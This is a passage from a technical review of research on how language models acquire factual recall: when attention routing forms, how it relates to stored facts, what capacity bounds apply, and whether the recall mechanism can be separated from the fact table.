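General heads made up 83% of the active heads at first and 55% at the end. They were also the most stable group. The sets of answer-specific heads at the last checkpoint and in the finished model had an overlap of only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). However, those two points are 1.9 trillion training tokens apart.

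The growth of specialised roles after general ones broadly fits the small-scale account. But "general" means something different here. In the biography study, general routing works for any subject. A general head in OLMo-7B may be part of such routing, or it may help predict ordinary words such as "the capital city of". The OLMo-7B study doesn't report how much attention the heads paid to the subject, which rose during the plateau in the biography study.

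In OLMo-7B, the attention heads kept changing roles long after accuracy was high, while the feed-forward layers changed much less. This fits less well with the idea that a model settles its routing early and then mainly adds facts to its feed-forward layers, which would leave the heads stable while the feed-forward layers kept changing. Most of the feed-forward layers had a general role from early on. Many took on relation-answer roles between about 147 billion and 168 billion tokens, around the time accuracy passed 80%, but those from the middle of the network upwards hardly changed roles.

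The study's method of assigning roles may explain part of this mismatch. It treats each feed-forward layer as one component, so a layer could store thousands of new facts without changing its role. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that the higher threshold they used for these layers may make them look more general than they are. Attention heads can easily gain or lose the answer-specific role. If an answer is one token long, a head gets this role by contributing to that single prediction, so a small change in its contribution near the threshold can change its role.

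Heads can also change while the function they serve remains. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied this for induction, which doesn't involve stored facts. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, induction heads help the model predict "B" by copying what followed the first "A". Xu tracked these heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

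At least three strong induction heads had appeared by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, all within roughly the first 2% of training. The first and final sets of heads overlapped by only about a third. Switching off some heads that had lost the induction pattern still made induction worse. Xu had one training run per model and few early checkpoints, so the exact times are uncertain. Xu did not test facts, but a recall circuit might also form early and then move from one set of heads to another.

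The OLMo-7B study begins at 20 billion tokens, by which point a smaller model can already have useful attention circuits. If the routing for recall forms about as early, the study would have missed most or all of its formation.

### Circuits for new facts in trained models

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued training four existing models on biographies of 50,000 people. Four fifths of the people were invented. The rest had the names of celebrities from Wikipedia but made-up facts, so that only the names were familiar. Each person had five facts and between 1 and 27 biographies, for a total of 133,408 biographies.

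To extract a recall circuit, the researchers treated each model as a network of connections, or edges, between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They ran a prompt such as "[name] lives in the city of" and then ran it again with a different person's name. The importance of an edge e from component u to component v is

S(e) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ḡ(v)

where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u with the original name and the substitute. The term ḡ(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, averaged over five points between the two prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would change if only this edge carried information about the wrong person. If u's output changes by 2 and the average gradient is 0.3, for example, the score is 0.6.

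They repeated this during training, using 300 examples for each kind of person. They kept enough of the highest-scoring edges for the circuit alone to achieve over 70% of the full model's performance.

To measure how concentrated the circuit was, they divided each edge's importance by the total and calculated the entropy of these shares, which is lower when a few edges account for most of the importance. In all four models, the entropy fell quickly at first and then much more slowly.

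| Model | Parameters | Edges kept | Turning point (epoch) | Average biographies per person by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 8,000 of 32,491 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 20,000 of 231,877 | 4 | 11 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 50,000 of 742,996 | 1 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 50,000 of 886,597 | 1 | 3 |

The researchers call the period before the turning point the formation phase and the one after it the optimisation phase. During formation, the set of edges also quickly became more like the final set. The larger models needed fewer biographies, but batch sizes and learning rates differed between models, so size may not be the only reason.

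The changes in individual heads more closely resemble the biography results. Ou and colleagues counted a head as a mover head if the subject's tokens contributed at least ten times as much as the relation's tokens to the head's effect on the answer, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. In both GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads grew from near zero during formation while the share of relation heads fell, and both shares then levelled off. In the biography model, too, attention was stronger on the relation early on and shifted towards the name before recall improved.

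This is weaker evidence for new routing than it first appears, because a head's effect on the answer depends on where it attends and what information is there. A head could already attend strongly to an invented person's name but have little effect because the model had stored nothing about that person. Once the model had learned some facts about the person, the head would become a mover head without any change in its attention pattern. Measuring the head's attention separately from its effect would show whether the attention pattern or the available information had changed.

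Ou and colleagues tested whether the choice of edges mattered. They took the lists of edges from four GPT-2 Small checkpoints: the initial one, those just before and just after the turning point, and the last. They measured how well each list worked with the weights from every stage of training. None of the lists improved during the formation phase. All of them improved during the optimisation phase, but by the end the two later lists performed 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. Changes in which edges made up the circuit therefore contributed to recall, although even the connections that mattered at the start became more useful as their weights changed.

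The researchers conclude that the middle and later layers first learn to extract information about the subject, and that the lower layers then add more information for them to extract. The evidence for the second step is mostly indirect. Recall kept improving while the structure of the circuit stayed stable, and the right answer began to appear in the middle and later layers before the final output.

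#### Why a trained model is a different test

GPT-2 Small had already learned English, and GPT-2 models can recall facts about real people, so the model already had some routing when the experiment began. During the formation phase, it may have been adapting existing heads to a new kind of text. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned biography models on new people, the text kept the same format and attention hardly changed.

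When Ou and colleagues continued training their finished GPT-2 Small on another set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed, which seems harder to reconcile with that stability. But attention patterns could stay much the same despite such a change, because edges depend on what components write as well as on where heads attend. The list of edges also has a fixed length, so edges near the cut-off can replace one another after small changes in importance.

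The comparison between groups of people is more informative about reuse. Circuits extracted using rarely mentioned people worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits extracted using that group. Circuits extracted using frequently mentioned people did poorly on rarely mentioned people. This suggests that the model used similar circuits for both groups but had stored less about the rarely mentioned people.

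The models also learned new facts faster for celebrity names than for invented ones. The facts were made up in both cases, so the models could not have known them beforehand. They may have learned faster for the familiar names partly because they already had distinctive vectors for them.

### Small gains at each exposure

In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding individual new facts to a large model's ordinary training. They wrote 120 passages about invented but realistic subjects and inserted them into the training text of OLMo models. They resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the settings of the original run. In two versions of the experiment, the model trained on each passage ten times, 100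 steps apart. One version repeated the passage word for word, and the other paraphrased it. In a third version, the model trained on each passage once.

After every step, the researchers measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answers. It rose soon after each exposure, then declined as the model trained on other text. Repeated exposures left a net gain, so knowledge accumulated gradually. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model would lose about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

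Exact repetition gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot more quickly, and the two methods had similar results by the end of the experiment.

The gains start with the first exposure, unlike in the biography model during its plateau. The two results are consistent if OLMo had built its routing before the experiment began. Later checkpoints also gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones, as we'd expect if the routing was in place by 170 billion tokens and changed little afterwards. But the same pattern could occur in a model that never had a plateau.

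The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model was an exception, because its learning was much less stable than that of later checkpoints. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more. This is compatible with a recall circuit that is still forming, but they didn't examine the model's attention.

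#### When a fact becomes recallable

Gradual learning can look sudden if we count only correct answers. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and the most probable wrong answer stays at 0.05. To overtake it, the right answer must become just over 50 times as likely, a rise of about 3.9 in log probability. If each exposure leaves a lasting gain of 0.2, that takes about 20 exposures. Until then, accuracy for this fact stays at zero, although the right answer becomes more probable with each exposure.

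Because the model forgets between exposures to a fact, their spacing matters as well as their number. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures long enough for the model to lose everything it gained from the last one. A fact that recurs less often than this would never become recallable, however long training continued. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter, measured in training tokens. The researchers extrapolated the threshold from the forgetting curves and expect it to vary between kinds of facts.

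### How often facts appear in real training text

To estimate how often and when a model was exposed to each fact in ordinary text, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts every sentence that contains both the subject and the answer, including alternative names such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". The count can include sentences that don't state the fact, such as one that mentions a company and a city without saying that the company has its headquarters there.

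*LMEnt* (2025) instead uses a record of which entity each passage mentions. This should be more accurate than searching for text strings, since "Washington" can be a city, a state or a president. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories appear in OLMo-2-13B's training text up to each checkpoint. A few countries appear very often and most appear far less. The paper studies how models compare countries, so its results on learning don't directly concern recall.

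*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tests recall in many languages using OLMo checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards. The probability of recalling a fact correctly rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency in the training data, so going from 10 to 100 occurrences would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This relationship appeared early in training, when the model acquired much of its factual knowledge, and became stronger as training continued.

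*LMEnt* reports a different time course. In its models, fact acquisition was highest in the last interval of training, when the learning rate was lowest, and the trends differed between relations. The two studies use different models, facts and ways of counting, so their results need not conflict. Together they give little reason to expect that large models start learning facts at a single moment.

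Frequency also matters when a trained model learns updated facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that an entity's frequency was the best predictor of whether OLMo and other models acquired or retained new knowledge about it. Models briefly improved on frequent entities and then got worse. They improved little or not at all on rare ones, some of which no model learned.

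None of these studies varied how often real entities appeared while keeping everything else the same. Frequent entities also tend to have longer articles and more varied descriptions. The synthetic experiments with uneven sampling have this control, but they use much simpler text.

#### A threshold caused by limited capacity

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* trains models on a mix of synthetic biographies and web text to find the share of biographies at which recall changes abruptly. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, but recall improved steadily once the share exceeded 30%. For models with 410 million parameters trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

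Longer training didn't remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of its training data, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The biography-only models left their plateau after far fewer repetitions.

The paper explains this by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything should use its capacity where it reduces the average loss most. Suppose one unit of capacity lowers the average loss by 3 units when used for web text and by 2 when used for biographies. The model should then ignore the biographies. If the biographies become twice as frequent, storing them lowers the loss by about 4 instead, and they become worth storing. Because all the people appear equally often, their facts become worth storing at the same point, and recall jumps.

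In this case, limited capacity could explain a long period without recall even if routing isn't missing. Both missing routing and limited capacity predict a loss near the no-knowledge baseline, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. Attention patching could help. If the small model still learned nothing when it used attention patterns from a model that recalled biographies, limited capacity would be the better explanation.

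The paper also finds that training on a random subset of the biographies helps when their share is low, because each remaining person then appears more often. This resembles the first stage of data warm-up, although here the benefit comes from making each fact more valuable to store. In ordinary text, facts have very different frequencies, so they should cross a capacity threshold at different times.

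### Why the total loss can hide a plateau

The biography plateau is clear in the attribute loss, but the loss reported for a large model averages over all tokens. If birthplaces make up one token in 10,000 and the loss on them falls from 6.7 to 0.7, the average falls by only 0.0006. Improvements in grammar or common phrases could easily hide such a change.

Induction is easier to see in the total loss than recall of one kind of fact, because repeated words and phrases are common and recall affects far fewer tokens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that examined 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text improved abruptly at around 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. Xu notes that this transition also appears as a bump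 in the loss curve.

Differences in how often facts appear spread the changes out further. Suppose a model needs ten exposures to start recalling a fact. It will start after 100 million tokens if the fact appears once every 10 million tokens, and after 100 billion if the fact appears once every 10 billion. Even if the loss on each fact stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, the total over millions of facts could fall smoothly.

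Overlapping skills cause the same problem. A head that learns to find the subject of a sentence may help with pronouns and verb endings as well as facts, so the total loss can fall while the routing forms. The model may even learn this routing mostly for grammar and later use it for recall, in which case recall might not have a long plateau.

Total loss also doesn't always show when a model stops recalling facts it has already learned. In one experiment in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same documents for 100 epochs. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell and then levelled off, but its recall peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed.

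Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. Kendiukhov reports that some researchers attribute sudden jumps in ability to all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, while others find jumps even with continuous measures. A search for recall plateaus should therefore use the loss on the answers.

#### A measurement that could reveal one

For real facts, the no-knowledge baseline is hard to calculate because a name can hint at the answer. One way around this is to compare each subject with others of the same kind. For a subject s with the answer a, let

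G = ln p(a | s, relation) − average of ln p(a | s′, relation)

where s′ runs over other subjects with different answers. For example, the first term could be the log probability of "Ottawa" after "Canada has the capital city of", and the second its average log probability when other countries replace Canada. In a relation-only stage, the model gives Ottawa the same probability each time and G is zero. If G stays near zero while the loss on the relation's answers has already levelled off, the model has a plateau for that relation.

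Researchers would need to calculate G separately for each relation and for groups of facts with similar frequency, counting exposures up to each checkpoint. They should choose the facts without checking whether the finished model knows them. They would also need many checkpoints from before 20 billion tokens. Pythia meets this last requirement, since its published checkpoints begin after the first training step. However, the tracing method that Hakimi and colleagues used doesn't work on Pythia.

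A plateau in G would not show that routing was missing, because G could also plateau if the facts were rare and the model had seen them too few times. Repeating the experiment by Chang and colleagues at much earlier checkpoints would help separate these causes. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same number of differently worded passages about new subjects and measure how much G rises. If the model is still building general routing, G should barely rise at the earliest checkpoints and rise much more at those after a certain point in training. If attention to the subjects rose shortly before that point, that would be much stronger evidence that large models learn to recall facts in the same order as the biography models.

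## Can the recall mechanism be separated from the stored facts?

If a model learns how to recall facts before it learns most of them, we might be able to describe the two separately, with a short account of how recall works and a list of what the model knows. The argument for this rests on three claims:

- Routing forms before the model has stored most of its facts.
- The same routing works for facts that the model learns later.
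- The stored part has to grow as facts are added, while the routing stays about the same size.

If all three are true, recall consists of a compact mechanism and a table with an entry for each fact, and a person could understand the mechanism without reading the table.

A model can learn two things at different times without storing them in different parts, so the order of learning doesn't by itself show that the recall mechanism can be separated from the stored facts. The linear model that Nichani and colleagues analysed learns the relation first and the subject later, but it stores the associations for both in the same matrix. The order can also change with the optimizer. The case for separation depends mostly on whether the routing is reusable and whether it stays small.

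### Routing that is the same for every subject

Attention patching showed that attention patterns become useful while the model still knows almost no facts, although patterns from later in training may also contain information about particular people. When biography models were trained on new people, their average attention patterns hardly changed. A more direct test is to force the same attention pattern for every subject and check whether the model can still recall facts.

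In its study of athletes and their sports, Google DeepMind separated the recall mechanism from the stored facts for part of the recall circuit in Pythia 2.8B. For athletes whose names have two tokens, the team fixed the attention patterns of the first two layers at their average values. Combining the names then amounted to adding a first-name vector and a last-name vector. First and last names use different parts of the vector space, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname. Earlier simplifications had already reduced accuracy, and fixing the patterns reduced it very little further. With this sum as input, five feed-forward layers could still identify the sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

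The fixed patterns can't contain information about individual athletes, so this part of the routing is general and easy to describe. But the whole study covers only one relation.

Whether a model can use the same routing for facts it learns later may depend on how the text presents them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on 20 pairs of invented facts. One pair was that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. Another only implied the facts, for example by giving the colours of several cities and then the colour of Andoria's capital.

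The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered all the simple questions correctly after training on either text. When a question combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the model was right 38.8% of the time after training on the direct text and 92.5% after training on the indirect text. The models trained on direct statements also gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

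Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, layer by layer, to find where the new knowledge was stored. Simple recall depended mainly on the middle layers after fine-tuning on the direct text, and on the lowest third of the layers after fine-tuning on the indirect text. So a model can store the same fact in different places, some more useful than others for tasks beyond simple recall. The experiment used only twenty pairs of facts, and fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model consults a single table of facts for every kind of question.

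### The smallest possible table

The stored part must grow because unrelated facts can't be compressed. Nichani and colleagues prove a lower bound for S subjects and R relations, where each relation has D possible answers and the facts are random. A model that predicts every answer with certainty must contain at least

S · R · log₂ D bits

plus a smaller amount for the lists of which answers belong to which relation. Those lists don't get longer when more subjects are added. The bound holds for any architecture and any training method, because it only counts how many different sets of facts the model would have to tell apart.

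Loss also has a lower bound when a model is too small to store every association. If the model has room for only half of a set of equally common associations, its average loss can't fall below about half of the no-knowledge baseline. If some associations are more common than others, the model does best by storing the most common ones.

The 59 bits per person in the biography experiments consist of 9.6 each for birthplace and current location, 7.6 for university, 6.6 for major, 9.0 for employer and 16.2 for birth date. A table of these facts for 64,000 people would take up less than half a megabyte.

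These figures cover the answers but not the names. The name lists allow 810 million full names, so recording which 64,000 of them belong to the population would take about 15 more bits per person. A model needs these bits to distinguish people in its training data from strangers. The biography models often gave confident answers about strangers, which suggests that they did not fully store this information.

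The number of parameters a table of stored facts would occupy depends partly on how often the model trains on each fact. In their 2024 paper on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if they train on each fact about 1,000 times, and about one bit if they train on it 100 times.

| People | Size of the table | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1 bit each |
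|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 3.8 million bits | 1.9 million (4% of the model) | 3.8 million (9%) |
| 256,000 | 15 million bits | 7.5 million (17%) | 15 million (34%) |

The percentages are for the default biography model, which has 44 million parameters. They are the smallest share of the parameters that the table could take up, and the actual share may be larger. Each person had only about 32 biographies in the default run, and a model with plenty of spare capacity doesn't have to store facts efficiently, so it might spread them over most of its weights. We therefore can't conclude that the other 96% of the parameters make up the recall mechanism.

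#### Why a matrix isn't a list

For the simplest associative memory, a single square matrix, the capacity is now known exactly in the limit of large sizes. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, consider n random input vectors, each with its own random output vector. They prove that a d × d matrix can rank every right answer first if

d² > 2n · ln n

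and that no matrix can do so if d² is clearly below this value. For 64,000 associations, d must be about 1,190, which gives the matrix 1.4 million entries, or 22 per association. Since picking one of 64,000 answers takes 16 bits, each entry stores about 0.7 bits. This is somewhat below Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, but their models aren't limited to a single matrix.

The logarithmic factor arises because the right answer must score higher than every wrong one. Interference gives each wrong answer a random score, and the highest of these scores tends to rise as the number of answers grows. Without the logarithmic factor, a matrix can no longer rank every right answer first, but it can still place them near the top, where later layers could select them.

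Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same threshold by a different route in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* and examined how the best matrix achieves it. A plain sum of outer products gives right answers high scores on average, but the scores vary widely. The best matrix instead raises each right answer's score just above that of its strongest competitor.

This weakens the comparison with a table, where we can cross out one line without affecting the rest. In a matrix near its capacity, the weights that store Zhu's birthplace are adjusted to accommodate everyone else's, so removing one association could disturb many others.

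### Two ways to divide the work

The lower bound doesn't determine which part of a transformer holds the facts. Nichani and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer with one attention layer can recall every fact in their task, where a subject and a relation appear among noise tokens. One construction stores the facts in the feed-forward layer, while another has no feed-forward layer and stores them in attention.

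The table gives the requirements for 64,000 subjects, six relations and up to 800 answers per relation, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| | Feed-forward layer stores the facts | Attention stores the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parameters | S × R = 384,000 | none |
| Total head dimension | S + R = 64,006 | S + R = 64,006 |
| Length of token vectors | small | at least 800 |

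A head's dimension is the length of the vectors it uses internally, and the total head dimension is the sum of the head dimensions. Each head has four matrices, so the number of attention parameters is four times the length of the token vectors times the total head dimension.

#### Routing that grows with the number of subjects

In both constructions, the attention layer has to grow with the number of subjects. If the token vectors have 64 entries, the attention layer would have about 16 million parameters and the feed-forward layer that stores the facts would have under a million, so the supposedly compact recall mechanism would be larger than the table of facts.

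Nothing in this task marks a token as a subject, so attention can distinguish "France" from noise only by using information specific to "France", and it needs separate information for "Japan". One head can hold this information for only about as many tokens as it has dimensions, so 64,000 subjects require many heads or very large ones.

The biography models can't be using such a method. In the usual transformer design, the head dimensions in each layer add up to the length of the token vectors. For the total across all layers to reach 64,006, an eight-layer model would need token vectors with about 8,000 entries, which would give it about 6 billion parameters. The biography model has 44 million parameters, yet it recalled 98% of the facts about 83,000 people.

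The biographies make routing easier because they use only 2,800 different first, middle and last names, however many people there are, and the names appear in predictable places within the templates. A head that can recognise a name by its parts or its position can find anyone's name. Routing can therefore stay small when subjects have something in common that attention can use. Natural text usually has shared clues too, including capital letters and sentence structure, but the capacity theorems don't guarantee them.

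#### Facts stored in attention

When attention stores the facts, the heads' value and output matrices link each subject to all its answers and each relation to all its possible answers. As in the linear model, the right answer gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

So attention can store facts without the feed-forward layers. But this takes about one parameter per fact only when there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, and can otherwise take many more. With six relations and 800 answers, each of the four kinds of attention matrix would need about 51 million entries in total to store 384,000 facts.

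Nichani and colleagues also trained models to see which arrangements gradient descent could find. On a set of 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations, with eight possible answers per relation), models with fewer feed-forward parameters could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention parameters. They still needed attention to find the subject and relation among the noise. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of parameters.

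In both constructions, the weights that set the attention patterns find the subject and relation, and other weights store the answers. This division separates the recall mechanism from the stored facts better than the division between attention and feed-forward layers does. It also fits Palit and co-workers' later finding that fine-tuning disturbed recall mostly through the value and output weights. However, a weight matrix that can store facts may also carry information between tokens, so the same matrix could do both.

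### Facts in the subject's own vector

The constructions above use fixed random token vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn these vectors and found a third place to store the facts, in the vectors themselves. Suppose we divide Zhu's vector into six blocks, one per relation, and write a code for Shanghai into the birthplace block. The feed-forward layer then only has to identify the relation in the prompt and pass on the matching block, so it doesn't need to store any information about Zhu.

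They prove that this works for N subjects when the length of the vectors and the width of the feed-forward layer both grow in proportion to R · log N. Doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of entries to each vector, but it also doubles the number of vectors, so the facts still take up space. The total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory, but the facts are stored in the vectors rather than in the layer that does the computation.

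Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. When the model could learn its subject vectors, 128 entries per vector were enough to recall all 65,536 facts, which is eight entries per fact. When the subject vectors were random and fixed, the model needed at least 512 entries per vector. They also varied the number of subjects while keeping the feed-forward layer's width at 64. The necessary vector length grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were learned, and roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when they were fixed.

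#### Giving a trained model new facts

In the most direct test of separation, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model and assigned every subject a new random answer for each relation. They worked out how the model encoded answers in its subject vectors, then wrote new vectors that encoded the new answers in the same way. The frozen feed-forward layer gave the new answer for a substantial share of the questions.

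A layer that had stored the old facts could not have done this. In this small model, then, the selection mechanism is separate from the table, and one can replace the table while keeping the mechanism. But the researchers computed the new vectors themselves, so the test doesn't show how easily the model could learn them from text. The models also spread their attention evenly over the short prompts, so they had no routing to learn.

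The biography model can't store facts in quite this way. Its vocabulary has no single token for James Frida Zhu, and many other people share the vectors for "James", "Frida" and "Zhu". The model has to compute a vector for the whole person, and the layers that compute it must contain the information that distinguishes him from others with similar names. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure may appear in the middle layers of real language models. The later layers could then be simple selectors, but the table would again be in the weights of the earlier layers.

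They found some support for this in five pretrained language models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear map to predict the output vector of the right answer from the vector at the last token of the subject's name. They scored each prediction by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. For facts about people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually between halfway and four fifths of the way through the network.

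This agrees with the standard account, in which the model adds information at the subject's name as the text passes through its layers. It doesn't show which weights supplied that information, or that the model uses it the way the linear map does.

#### What happens when space runs out

A model's mistakes can also help show how it stores facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models whose subject vectors were too short for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Between 78% and 84% of the models' errors were answers for the right subject but the wrong relation, because the blocks for different relations overlapped. At about 57% accuracy, such errors made up 39% of the mistakes in a model with fixed random vectors, compared with 84% in a model with learned vectors.

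In the experiment by Li and co-workers with questions about 8,192 people, models often made errors about the person but rarely about the relation. This doesn't necessarily count against storage in the subject's vector, because the tasks differ. In the biographies, a city is never a possible employer, so a model can rule out most answers to the wrong relation, whereas in the task with 4,096 subjects, all the relations share the same answers. The Li experiment also didn't test models that had run out of space.

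#### Questions that need two lookups

A compact mechanism and one table of facts may be enough to recall single facts but not to combine them. To name the mother of Zhu's wife in one forward pass, a model must look up his wife and then her mother. By the time it has found the wife, it has passed the layers that performed the lookup and can't go back to them.

Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways around this. The model can store a complete lookup table in the feed-forward layer at every step, so two lookups need two copies of the table. Alternatively, each subject's vector can contain the answers to every possible chain of questions, which for 16 relations means 256 two-step chains. They also prove a lower bound showing that some extra storage of this kind is hard to avoid.

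If the model writes down the wife's name before continuing, the problem disappears, because her name is now part of the text and the model can use the same table again. So whether recall divides neatly into one mechanism and one table depends partly on whether the model can write out its intermediate answers.

### Looking for facts in individual neurons

Even if the stored facts make up a separate part of the model, we may not be able to read them. In December 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported their attempt to reverse-engineer how about 50,000 neurons in five feed-forward layers of Pythia 2.8B turn an athlete's name into the athlete's sport.

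#### Two hypotheses about the lookup

Google DeepMind tested three predictions of the simplest hypothesis about how a model recalls facts about athletes, and all three failed. The hypothesis was that each relevant neuron responds to the full names of several athletes and promotes every fact the model has stored about them. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also wrongly respond to Michael Duncan, but such errors could cancel out because other neurons respond to other sets of names.

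Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly damaged recall, which suggests that the neurons don't each work alone. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, how much a neuron mattered for one fact had almost no relationship to how much it mattered for another, except between two facts whose answers were years. This suggests that the same neurons don't supply every fact about a person. For the median athlete, the neurons that send information to the output accounted for only about 23% of the effect of combining the first and last names, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

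The team then considered a two-stage lookup, in which the early layers would turn each name into an arbitrary code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike, and the later layers would link each code to a sport. If so, the early layers should contain no more information about the sport than the name tokens do. A simple classifier could predict the sport from the name tokens with 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, but its accuracy then rose fairly steadily through the layers. The early layers also responded more strongly to the names of known athletes than to unfamiliar combinations of the same first and last names, although arbitrary coding should produce similar responses to both.

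The evidence fits a weaker version, in which the early layers mostly produce codes but also add some information about the sport. The team couldn't find a convincing way to test this version.

One neuron had a partly understandable role. It tended to respond more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". It strengthened a result that earlier layers had partly computed, and explaining it did not explain how the model identified baseball players.

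#### Why there may be nothing simpler to find

Google DeepMind later argued that this failure was to be expected. We can explain how a network recognises a cat by finding neurons for edges, ears and fur, because these features are useful for many cats. A list of unrelated facts has no such features. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for hardly helps to predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so an intermediate step can only be some mixture of individual cases.

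Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. We can describe the neuron completely by listing these numbers, but the list is just another lookup table. Adding up thousands of such tables gives the right sport for each athlete, without any of the tables having a simpler meaning. By this argument, the only complete explanation of a pure lookup is a list of every input with its output.

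The argument is strongest for random facts, such as those in the biographies. But many real facts follow rules of thumb. For example, an English plural usually ends in "s", with exceptions such as "children", and a person's name gives some indication of where they were born. A model can use such regularities, and researchers can look for them inside it, so only the exceptions have to be listed.

It also leaves open whether the entries have readable labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, many well-known people and places do have a neuron that responds mostly to that person or place. If a neuron stands for Barack Obama, we can find his entry in the table, even though we can't work out its contents from a general rule. Storing information about millions of obscure people this way would take a great many neurons, and the evidence for such neurons comes mainly from famous subjects.

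### Building the table separately

Researchers can try to build a model from separate parts instead of taking a trained one apart. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for writing chosen facts directly into a feed-forward layer, which can then return them without retraining. The method calculates the layer's weights from an input vector for each fact and an output vector for each answer. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, storing K facts with V possible answers takes a number of parameters proportional to K · log V, which is as good as the lower bound allows when the answer vectors are suitably arranged.

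This shows that a feed-forward layer can serve as a table whose contents we know exactly. The method takes the input vectors as given, though, so the routing and early layers still have to produce the right vector from the text. If two forms of a name produce different vectors, the table treats them as different subjects unless it contains an entry for each.

Some newer architectures have a separate place for stored information. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2026 design by Cheng and co-workers that adds lookup vectors at each layer. Looking up a vector takes much less computation than multiplying by a large matrix, so a model can have a large table without becoming much slower. Cheng and co-workers designed it for efficiency, and the design doesn't guarantee that all the facts are in the lookup vectors. Training may still put some of them in the ordinary weights if that lowers the loss.

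A good test of a model designed to store facts in a separate memory would be to replace the memory's contents. If the answers change to match the new contents while grammar and other abilities stay the same, the facts are in the memory and the recall mechanism is elsewhere. If the old answers persist, the model has kept some facts in its other weights. The frozen-layer experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues is a small version of this test, but success in a model designed this way wouldn't show that an ordinary transformer separates its facts in the same way.

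### What a description of recall could include

A short description of a biography model could cover the steps of the standard account, from gathering the name to producing the answer. It could also include the heads involved, how they recognise a name, and the six relations with their possible answers. This description would not need to change if the population grew from 64,000 to 256,000 people.

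A description of the recall mechanism would be longer for a large language model. Chughtai and colleagues found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer, and some attention heads specialise in particular kinds of information. The description might therefore grow with the number of relations and the ways of asking about them. It would also need to cover the rules of thumb that let a model guess some facts from others.

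A short description of the recall mechanism can explain why the model sometimes confuses people with similar vectors, but not which people it will confuse. That depends on the learned vectors and the stored associations, as does the model's recall that Zhu was born in Shanghai. There are 384,000 such facts for 64,000 people, and no description of the mechanism can shorten that list.

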